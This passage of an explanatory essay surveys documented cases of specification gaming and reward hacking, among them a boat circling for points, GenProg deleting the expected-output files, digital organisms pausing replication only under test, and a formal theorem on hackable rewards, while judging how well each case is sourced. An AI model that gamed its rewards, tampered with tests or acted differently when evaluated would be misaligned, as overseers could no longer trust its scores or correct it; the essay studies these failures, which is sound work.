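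The jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw them into the air. Sims warned that any bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". "Inevitably" is a little strong, because a creature has to stumble on a bug before selection can favour exploiting it, but a population that tries thousands of strange movements has plenty of chances to find one.

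### An aircraft that stopped without any force

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would quickly and safely stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Programs scored well if they put little stress on the plane, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force was too large a number for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force means no stress on the plane, so those programs got a perfect score for a landing that would have wrecked it.

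Suppose a program stores the force as a whole number from 0 to 65,535. Adding 1 to the maximum gives 0, like a car's mileage counter that has run out of digits. A force of 60,000 gets a terrible score, but 65,536 counts as 0 and 65,600 counts as 64. The program therefore scores a whole range of huge forces as gentle, which may be why evolution found the exploit so quickly.

The anecdote's title calls this a floating-point overflow, which is odd because floating-point numbers, the usual format for decimals, normally turn into a special value for infinity when they get too large. Whole numbers roll over to zero instead, so Feldt's simulator may have converted the force to a whole number at some point.

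The failure led Feldt to ideas about using evolution to find bugs on purpose. Lehman and colleagues credit this work with helping to start the field of search-based software engineering.

### Riding a box in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, mostly at the AI company OpenAI, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The arena contained boxes and ramps that the agents could grab, move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, and the first 96 were a preparation period, when the seekers couldn't move and neither team could gain or lose points.

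No reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and "surf" the box across the arena to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

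Surfing works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. If it holds the box it is standing on, the box moves with it. A real person can't do this, because as they pull the box forwards, their feet push it backwards. They would have to push against something outside the box, such as the floor.

The first 132.3 million games took 34 hours, so 380 million would take about four days at that rate. A researcher who stopped after two days would have seen sensible play and no sign of the flaw. Krakovna and colleagues similarly warn that a slightly wrong specification can look fine until the learning improves, although here the algorithm stayed the same and only played more games.

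It's hard to say whether box surfing counts as specification gaming. Baker and colleagues present it as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, but they also list it in their discussion among unwanted behaviours that exploit inaccuracies in the environment. Both descriptions make sense. They wanted to know whether competition would keep producing new strategies, and it did, but this one would be useless to anyone training a real robot.

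According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, hiders also used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it indefinitely. OpenAI says in its post on the experiment that agents quite often find ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

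Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in these stories is a false assumption about the environment, which designers can also make about the real world, even though physics has no bugs. They imagine a system that manages road traffic, whose designers have assumed that the routing software contains no security holes. Exploiting such a hole would be worse than box surfing in one respect, because the exploit would keep working in the real software, whereas a robot that has learned to surf on boxes will fail on its first day in a real room and its designers will notice.

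### A boat that didn't need to finish the race

Games are popular for testing learning algorithms because they come with a score, so researchers don't have to write a reward themselves. But the people who designed the score had human players in mind.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect racing ability, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

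The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average.

Suppose a human hits 40 targets in an 80-second race. A boat that circles the lagoon every 5 seconds, hitting three targets per lap, completes 16 laps in that time and hits 48 targets, 20% more than the human. Better steering would increase its lead, because it could complete more laps and hit more targets. A benchmark that recorded only the score would rank this agent as a better racer than the human.

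Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, like the bonus the soccer robot got for touching the ball. OpenAI's account doesn't quite support this, because in it, players earn their score from the targets. If that score was the agent's whole reward, the targets couldn't have distracted it from a reward for finishing, because there wasn't one.

### The blinking platforms of Q\*bert

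In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and tries to avoid enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used the game in *Back to Basics* to test a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s. In each round, the program made 798 variants of a neural network by adding random noise to its 1.7 million settings. It played the game with each variant and combined the best 50 into the network for the next round.

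One network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game failed to advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say they don't know why. The previous best score was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues, and even the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, didn't know about the bug.

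The exploit was unreliable. The researchers tested the finished network in 30 games, each of which began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, and it scored low in 22 of them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks this way, which averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The highest average must be this network's, but probably none of its games scored close to that, since each either triggered the bug or didn't. An average can therefore hide this kind of exploit, which would be obvious from a list of individual scores.

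Another network stopped trying to complete the level. It waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. Killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so the network could do this over and over.

### Pausing Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presented a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console. The program works out what counts as progress from how values in the console's memory change during a short recording of a person playing, so it doesn't need a reward for each game.

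Murphy combined these values into lexicographic orderings, which work like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. In a game, the level number might come first and the player's position second, so the start of level 2 ranks above the end of level 1. The program then tries sequences of button presses on an emulator, software that imitates the console, and looks for the ones that make the most progress.

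*Specification Gaming Examples* reports that the program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Once the blocks have piled up to the top, every ordinary move soon ends the game, which probably makes the remembered values fall or stop rising. Pausing keeps them as they are. Removing the pause button would prevent this, but the program would then lose, because it still couldn't play Tetris well.

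The same program reportedly forced a draw in an ice hockey game by exploiting a bug that made an opposing player disappear. Pausing is a legitimate feature of Tetris and the disappearing player was a bug, but a search over button presses does not distinguish between them when both lead to good results.

### The repair program that deleted the answers

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, uses software tests as its fitness function, so a candidate that passes more tests is likely to have more offspring. *Specification Gaming Examples* cites a 2013 paper by Westley Weimer as the source for two of GenProg's best-known failures.

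In one case, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. A typical test of this kind fails a list if any number is smaller than the one before, so an empty list passes because it has no numbers to compare.

The test also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Checking only length and order isn't enough, because a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 and pass. A human programmer would take this requirement for granted, which is probably why nobody had written it down.

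In another experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and with those files gone, the test gave every candidate a perfect score.

*Specification Gaming Examples* says that GenProg "learns" to delete the files, which is misleading if every candidate then got the same perfect score. Selection favours a behaviour only if it gives a candidate a higher score than its rivals. Deleting the files raised the rivals' scores just as much, so it looks more like an accident that broke the test than a strategy that evolution refined.

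A limit on processor time also failed, because GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. After researchers changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviours, GenProg produced working repairs. Language models that write code can exploit tests in similar ways.

### Organisms that stopped replicating in the test

Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to exclude this effect, so each time a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

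Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received those inputs and replicated quickly otherwise. His rule removed only mutants that replicated too fast, so one that didn't replicate at all in the test could pass.

The mutants don't need to understand the test to do this. A fast mutant is deleted if it behaves the same everywhere, but it survives and spreads if a chance mutation makes it stop on the test inputs.

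Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, which helped, but the rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks only sometimes. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards. If each mutant had been tested ten times instead of once, only about one in a thousand of these would have passed every test. But a mutant that performed the tasks 5% of the time would still have passed all ten about 60% of the time, though it would have gained a smaller advantage.

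The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent during the experiment itself and remove any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors, so the organisms no longer had a separate test to respond to.

### Gaming the reward or tampering with it

Victoria Krakovna uses the boat race and the blinking platforms to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the designer has chosen the wrong reward, and the agent exploits it as written. Reward tampering is possible when somebody has implemented the reward incorrectly, or when the reward is part of an environment the agent can affect. The boat gamed its reward, because points for targets are a poor measure of racing. She counts the blinking platforms as tampering because they gave points that the game's programmers presumably never meant to award.

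The distinction affects how the problem can be fixed. A programmer could remove the bug from Q\*bert without changing the scoring rules. CoastRunners seems to have worked exactly as its programmers intended, so debugging it would not have made the boat finish the race.

By the same standard, Feldt's aircraft belongs with Q\*bert, because rewarding low stress was sensible but the computer calculated the stress wrongly. The empty list belongs in the same group as the boat, because the test ran as written.

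Other cases are harder to classify, including the network that jumped off the edge in Q\*bert to lure enemies after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the network lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain another. If so, the game worked properly but its rewards were badly balanced, which makes this reward gaming. Lehman and colleagues say that a bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life, which makes it tampering. The behaviour on the screen is the same either way, and Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers.

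In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent made a key reappear so that it could collect it again. *Specification Gaming Examples* first attributes this to a flaw in the emulator, then adds that it may be an intentional feature of the game. Whether the agent was gaming or tampering therefore depends on what the game's programmer intended.

Murphy's program doesn't fit the distinction well either. Nobody designed its objective for Tetris, so it's hard to say whether the design or the implementation was at fault.

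The 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues uses "tampering" more narrowly, for interference with whatever holds or calculates the reward, and treats simulator bugs separately. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds a third kind, influencing the people whose feedback trains a reward model.

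On this narrower definition, the blinking platforms don't count, because the network only reached a situation where Q\*bert miscalculates points and never changed how the game calculates them. GenProg's deleted files are a better example, because the candidate tampered with the scoring code's inputs by removing data the code relied on, though it left the code itself alone.

Krakovna once remarked that there were no real examples of an agent gaining control of the channel that delivers its reward. The case of the deleted files comes close, but "control" is too strong a word because the deletion gave every candidate the same score. If only the candidate that deleted the files had benefited, selection would have favoured deleting them, and later generations would probably have done it too.

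## How well documented are these cases?

The evidence for these cases ranges from experiments on more than 100,000 X-rays to a single tweet. Most people come across them in lists, which tend to give a case based on a tweet about as much space as one based on an experiment.

### How the lists came about

Gwern Branwen's list is part of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, his essay on a popular story about a neural network and tanks. He concluded that the story was probably false and offered the list as a source of better examples. Some entries quote a paper at length, while others are a single line with a link or a name.

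Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes through mailing lists on artificial evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They describe the accounts as first-hand and fact-checked, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

Some of these stories might otherwise have disappeared. One example is from 1997, when students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by requesting a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. At one byte per square, even a board of 10,000 by 10,000 squares would need 100 MB of memory, more than most desktop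 computers had at the time.

Lehman and colleagues also explain why papers rarely mention such events. The surprise often has nothing to do with the research question, and many scientists think it too subjective to report. By convention, papers describe only the experiments that finally worked.

Victoria Krakovna's list combined several earlier collections and had 30 entries when she published it in April 2018. Anyone can suggest a case through an online form. Krakovna edits the summaries and decides whether each case is specification gaming or only a surprising solution. At one point she estimated that the list had taken her about ten hours, which is too little time to investigate whether dozens of cases happened.

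Krakovna and colleagues reported that the list had around 60 examples by April 2020. The copy in *Specification Gaming Examples*, stored in April 2024, has 62, the newest from 2021. AI Impacts' undated summary, *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, gives over 70, presumably for a later version.

The lists are not independent. Of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, 14 came from Lehman and colleagues and 10 from Branwen. The disk classifier is one of those 10, so its appearance on both lists is not additional evidence for it. Krakovna's entry for the Roomba is worded slightly differently from Branwen's and credits a Tumblr blog that had copied the tweet.

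Copying can also introduce mistakes. According to the mushroom entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the networks didn't learn any features of the "input images". Lehman and colleagues don't mention images. In their account, simulated agents came across food and poison, and were rewarded for eating the food and punished for eating the poison. The poisonous objects changed every generation, so each agent had to learn during its lifetime which ones were poisonous. Both versions describe the same trick, but the list gives the wrong idea of the experiment.

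### The neural network that was supposed to find tanks

In a common version of the tank story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on photographs of forest with and without tanks, and it got every held-out photograph right. But it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

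Branwen collected many versions of this story, and almost every detail varies. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in a 1992 article, put the tanks in the sunny photographs. A 2002 lecture at Rice University set the story during the 1991 Gulf War, with the network controlling robot tanks that start "firing like crazy" on hazy days. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In another version, the clue is the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer came back after lunch. Chris Brew remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

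For more than five years, Branwen and several others looked for an original source and found only people citing each other. People who retold the story tended to leave out doubts about it. The 1992 article calls it a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus omitted that word when he retold it in a book that year.

Minsky told another story in the same 2011 talk that is much easier to believe than the one about the tanks. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to separate the two groups. His friend checked and agreed. Minsky couldn't quite remember which corner, but he knew the researcher and had found the clue himself, whereas he named neither the researchers nor the institution in the tank story.

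The tank story may have started with a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where someone presented a network that could detect tanks. He recalled objecting that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had tested this. Branwen thinks people repeated the suggestion until they took it for fact, and then invented an ending in which the Army discovered the mistake.

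Branwen suspects that the speaker was presenting work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system to find tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If so, brightness is an unlikely explanation, because the system processed the photographs with a Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbours. For example, it might multiply a point's brightness by 4 and subtract the brightness of the four points around it. A point of 100 surrounded by points of 90 gives 400 − 360 = 40. If the whole picture is 50 brighter, the result is still 600 − 560 = 40.

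But this doesn't settle what Fredkin saw. He remembered a "random net" that someone had trained, whereas Kanal and Randall calculated their weights by statistical methods, so he may have seen a different project. In that case, he could have been right about the network at the meeting. There is still no evidence for the failed test at the Pentagon, and Branwen's conclusion that the usual story probably never happened seems well supported.

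### A husky in the snow

Another popular story is about a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by looking for snow. Branwen found it in a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk, who presents the shortcut as an accident, but Ribeiro and colleagues had made the classifier bad on purpose. They describe it in Nikolaychuk's source, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's answers.

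The researchers chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed 27 people ten of its answers. Two were wrong: a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations of the answers, 10 of the 27 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

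The experiment is good evidence that explanations help people notice a bad classifier, though the sample was small. It doesn't show how often classifiers go wrong in this way by accident, because the researchers deliberately made this one do so.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a more dramatic story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit. In it, a simulated drone sent to destroy enemy air defences killed its operator because the operator sometimes stopped it from attacking. According to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, Hamilton said the system was then trained with a penalty for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to call off attacks.

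The society added a correction to its website on 2 June, after the story had spread online. The society wrote that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and didn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible, PolitiFact reports. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told reporters the same thing, according to Task & Purpose.

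The drone story was easy to believe because closing one loophole can open another, as in the story of the thrown hammer. But some details should have raised questions. A drone can learn to destroy a tower in a simulator only if somebody has put the tower in, made it destructible, and programmed the operator's orders to stop when the tower falls. A programmer who did all that would already have thought of the loophole.

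Hamilton held a senior post and spoke as though he had been involved, so neither a speaker's position nor the word "we" is enough to establish that something happened. The same caution applies to the Roomba and disk classifier cases, because each also rests on one person's account.

### How much can anyone check?

One of Branwen's entries describes a NASA program that planned a Mars mission. It was supposed to use food, water and electricity to maximize the crew's combined days of survival. The best plan was to kill two-thirds of the crew and keep the survivor alive for as long as possible. The entry credits the story to a user called iand675 and gives no other details.

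As told, the plan doesn't quite make sense. With 900 daily rations, a crew of three survives for 300 days and a single person for 900, so the total is 900 person-days either way. Killing people would help only if something else favoured a small crew, such as equipment that could recycle enough water for one person but not for three. The story may leave out such a detail, but there is no way to find out without a source.

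The table below grades this case and twelve others by how much an outsider can check. The grade does not measure how likely the story is to be true. Thomas Dietterich's story about the insects, for example, is informal but easy to believe, because he is a well-known researcher describing an embarrassing mistake in his own project.

| Case | Kind of evidence | What there is to check |
|---|---|---|
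| Horses and the copyright tag | Published, with data others can get | A standard set of photographs, and tests that erased the tag or pasted it elsewhere |
| COVID-19 and the source of the X-rays | Published, with data others can get | X-rays from public collections, and tests at other sites |
| Blinking platforms in Q\*bert | Published, on a game others can get | The training method, average scores and a video |
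| Flipped brick | Mentioned in a paper | A few words and a video |
| Twitching swimmers | Mentioned in a paper | A general warning from Sims in 1994, and a fuller account in 2018 |
| GenProg's deleted files | Mentioned in a paper | Short accounts co-written by one of GenProg's researchers |
| Tic-tac-toe player | Mentioned in a paper | An account co-written by the teacher, 21 years later |
| Insects and bubbles | First-person informal report | Dietterich's description |
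| Disk-timing classifier | First-person informal report | One forum comment |
| Backwards Roomba | First-person informal report | One tweet |
| Thrown hammer | Second-hand | Alex Irpan's report of what someone told him |
| Mars mission | Untraced | One line and a user name |
| Tanks and the weather | Untraced, probably false | Many versions that contradict each other |

Of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, 28 link to a video or picture. A video is good evidence of what a robot did, but it usually doesn't show which reward led to it. The video of the flipped brick, for example, can't show whether the mistake was in the grasping reward or in the objective for the whole task. A lecture at the University of Illinois in spring 2026 attributed it to the objective for the whole task.

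### Repeating the Roomba and the disk experiment

Neither Branwen's list nor Krakovna's mentions a replication of the Roomba case or the disk classifier case. The closest is probably Inq's simulated robots, which also drove backwards but had a different reward.

Somebody could check the central claim about the Roomba in about twenty minutes, without machine learning. They could program the robot to drive forwards for ten minutes and backwards for ten minutes in the same room, turning at random when it gets stuck, and then calculate the reward for each direction. A camera could count the collisions the bumper missed. If driving backwards earns more reward and hits more furniture, the reward does favour driving backwards despite the collisions. Training a network would then show whether it learns to drive backwards on its own, and repeating the training with a rear bumper would show whether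 the missing bumper was the reason.

The disk experiment needs an old spinning hard drive, two folders of pictures and a program that times how long each picture takes to load. If load times don't differ between the folders, evolved programs would have no timing difference to exploit, and the researcher can stop after an afternoon. If they do differ, the researcher can evolve small programs that have access to both a clock and the pixels. For comparison, the researcher could also save the pictures in random order.

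A successful replication would show that these things can happen, which is all that most people who tell the stories need. It couldn't show that they happened to Smingleigh in 2018 or to Ierymenko in or before 2013. A failed replication would prove even less, because neither described the set-up in enough detail for anyone to copy it exactly.

### What a list of cheats can show

One well-documented case is enough to show that specification gaming happens. A long list also shows how many forms it takes, even if a few entries are doubtful. *Specification Gaming Examples* would still have 60 cases without the Roomba and the disk classifier.

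A list like this can't show how often gaming happens, because nobody submits the runs that went well. The rate would be about 0.6% if the 62 entries came from 10,000 training runs, but about 0.0006% if they came from 10 million.

The true number of cases is also unknown, and it could be much larger than 62. Suppose 100 researchers each find that a robot has cheated. Most fix the reward and publish the version that worked, a few tell the story at a conference, and one fills in Krakovna's form, which adds one case to the list. That case is likely to be funny and easy to see, like a robot that vibrates against a ball. Duller cases may never be mentioned, and the list can't include cheating that nobody noticed.

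Krakovna and colleagues write that these behaviours "are common" and that they have collected around 60 examples, but the examples don't establish that the behaviours are common. Lehman and colleagues are more careful, saying that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for is "likely" the most common way evolution surprises them. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how often surprises occur. A survey would still depend on what people remember. A better method is to give many systems the same tasks and count every result, as researchers have begun to do with language models.

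Krakovna has a good argument for the list that holds even if gaming is rare. She has found that when people hear about one loophole, they tend to reply that the designer could simply close it. That reply is less convincing after 50 examples, because each loophole looks obvious only in hindsight. In most of the documented cases, though, the designers did close the loophole once they saw it, so the examples are better evidence that people fail to foresee loopholes than that they can't fix them.

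According to AI Impacts, Krakovna considers the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing the examples on the list and cases from human institutions. She says it can be a judgment call whether a language model's bad answer is due to gaming or just a lack of ability. The length of any future list will partly depend on how its editor judges such answers.

### Is it harmless to repeat a false story?

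Neil Fraser, who published a version of the tank story in 1998, admitted that it might be apocryphal but said that this didn't really matter, because the story illustrated the problem perfectly. That is reasonable if the story is only meant to explain an idea, but people usually tell it as something that happened, and listeners then take it as evidence.

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story. He argues that discussion of AI risk already relies too much on fiction, and that people can't learn from a myth how common or serious biased data is. Researchers who build tools to detect the problem need real cases to test them on. He also worries that the story makes people complacent, since it suggests that neural networks are toys whose failures are amusing and easy to diagnose.

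Writers have little reason to keep using the tank story when the copyright tag on the horse photographs illustrates the same point and anyone can download the photographs. But Branwen's standard also applies to his own list, which includes the Mars mission among published experiments without marking it as less certain. The Roomba and disk classifier stories are better documented because each has a known source, and a few extra words would make clear that the source is one person's report.

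## What do the cases have in common?

The cases follow much the same pattern. The designer wants something that a computer can't measure directly, so the program measures a proxy. The proxy matches the designer's intention for the behaviour they have in mind, but not for some other behaviour. The search tries enough behaviours to find one that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. The score alone doesn't show that this has happened, because points earned by gaming look like any others.

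The problem goes away if any one of these conditions is absent. A network that only receives pixels can't time a disk, however badly somebody has arranged the files. A person can see the Roomba hit a chair, but the training program doesn't receive that information.

The proxy also has to be right most of the time, or nobody would use it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a 2019 case in which Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model on human ratings. A mistake reversed the sign of the reward, and a new training run started while the researchers slept. The model learned to write obscenities. The reward was wrong for nearly every text, so anyone watching would have noticed at once. The flaw in using the Roomba's bumper is harder to notice, because the bumper works well as long as the robot drives forwards.

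### Where the gap lay

The cases differ in where the proxy and the intention came apart:

| Where the gap lay | Case | What scored well | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Backwards Roomba | No presses on the front bumper | No collisions |
| Main reward | Boat race | Hitting targets | Finishing the race |
| Shaping term | Soccer robot | Touching the ball | Scoring goals |
| Simulator | Aircraft braking | A force too large for the computer to store | A gentle stop |
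| Test | GenProg's sorting program | An empty list | The same numbers in order |
| Data | Pneumonia network | Recognising the hospital | Recognising pneumonia |
| Physical channel | Disk-timing classifier | Timing the disk | Recognising the picture |

Some cases fit more than one row. The disk-timing classifier relied on a physical channel, but also on the pictures being stored by class, which is a fault in the data. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes an agent that had to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. The agent found a precise way of pressing against the sensor that kept it active after the contact ended. The sensor gave the wrong reading, but only because of a bug in the simulation. Every human demonstrator had done the task as intended, so their examples didn't reveal the bug.

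### A definition that doesn't mention cheating

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares two reward functions, which we can think of as the proxy and the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under the first, and J₂(π) for its total under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

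J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one total and lowers the other. If no switch does that, the pair is unhackable.

The Roomba's numbers meet the definition. Switching from forwards to backwards raised the reward the program gave from 0.2 to 0.3 a second, but lowered the reward with every collision counted from 0.2 to −0.2. (Rewards per second are enough here if every run lasts equally long.)

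A rear bumper that misses some collisions is a more interesting test. The next table shows the reward the program would give for three policies, depending on how many rear collisions the bumper registers. The last row shows the true reward, because there the bumper registers every collision.

| Rear collisions registered | Forwards | Standing still | Backwards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
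| 40% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | No |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | No |

At 40%, driving forwards earns the most, so training that works properly would produce the right behaviour. The pair is still hackable, because reversing earns more than standing still when it should earn less. The definition counts any two policies ranked in the wrong order, even if their order may never matter.

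Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how hard it is to tell by inspection whether a proxy reward is hackable. The robot chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

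Ignoring differences between rooms can be safe too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a reward of 1 for each clean room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable. The robot earns 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for the kitchen, but the owner would rather have the kitchen clean, because it is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5.

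### Why almost every proxy is hackable

These examples allow only a few policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that the exceptions disappear once an agent may use any stationary policy, meaning any rule that sets the probability of each action from the current state alone. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.

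The proof is easiest to follow if the agent can also toss a coin at the start of a run and remember the result. Assume that two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both. The agent can reach any average reward in between by tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two policies. This gives each reward a scale from 0 (always the worst policy) to 1 (always the best).

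Every other policy has a place on each scale. If its two places differ, take the coin-tossing policy halfway between them. That policy is better than the original under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. For an unhackable pair, the two places must therefore match for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The Roomba with the 60% bumper shows this happening. On the true scale, standing still earns 0, halfway between −0.2 for reversing and 0.2 for driving forwards. On the program's scale, it is at the bottom, level with reversing. A robot that drives forwards in a quarter of its runs and backwards in the rest falls halfway between those two positions. It earns more than standing still from the program, 0.05 a second on average, but its true reward is lower, at −0.1. The pair of rewards was unhackable when the robot had only three policies,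 but it becomes hackable once the robot can choose between them at random.

A stationary policy chooses each action based only on the current state, so it can't toss a coin once and keep following the result. In a hallway, a robot that tosses once and then keeps going left or right will reach one end, while a robot that tosses again at every step will move back and forth near the middle. The proof for stationary policies therefore uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. We can treat these frequencies as a policy's coordinates on a map. To get the policy's total reward, we multiply each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and add up the results, so each reward function is like a flat slope across the map. If two slopes point in different directions, there is always a short step that goes up one and down the other.

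The argument requires a policy that can be changed slightly in any direction, and any policy that gives every action some chance can be. Considering only policies that are close to the best doesn't help, because some of those can also be changed this way.

A finite set of policies is more like a few scattered points with nothing in between. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if at least two of the policies have different coordinates, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. In the bumper table, for example, the reward for reversing rises as the bumper gets worse, until it passes the reward for standing still. Before it does, the two rewards must be equal, and at that point two policies that were ranked are tied, but no pair has switched order.

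Potential-based shaping is one safe way to change a reward even with all policies allowed, because it leaves their order the same.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but it does not show that training will make it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also treats the two rewards alike, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. That policy would make the dishwashing reward hackable, but training is very unlikely to find it.

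They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Hackability follows from the theorem, since a learned reward will hardly ever rank every policy correctly. The claim about safety needs evidence about which policies training finds, and they also say that people have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. The theorem is more useful as a warning against assuming that a reward is safe because it is nearly right.

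### Four ways for a measure to fail

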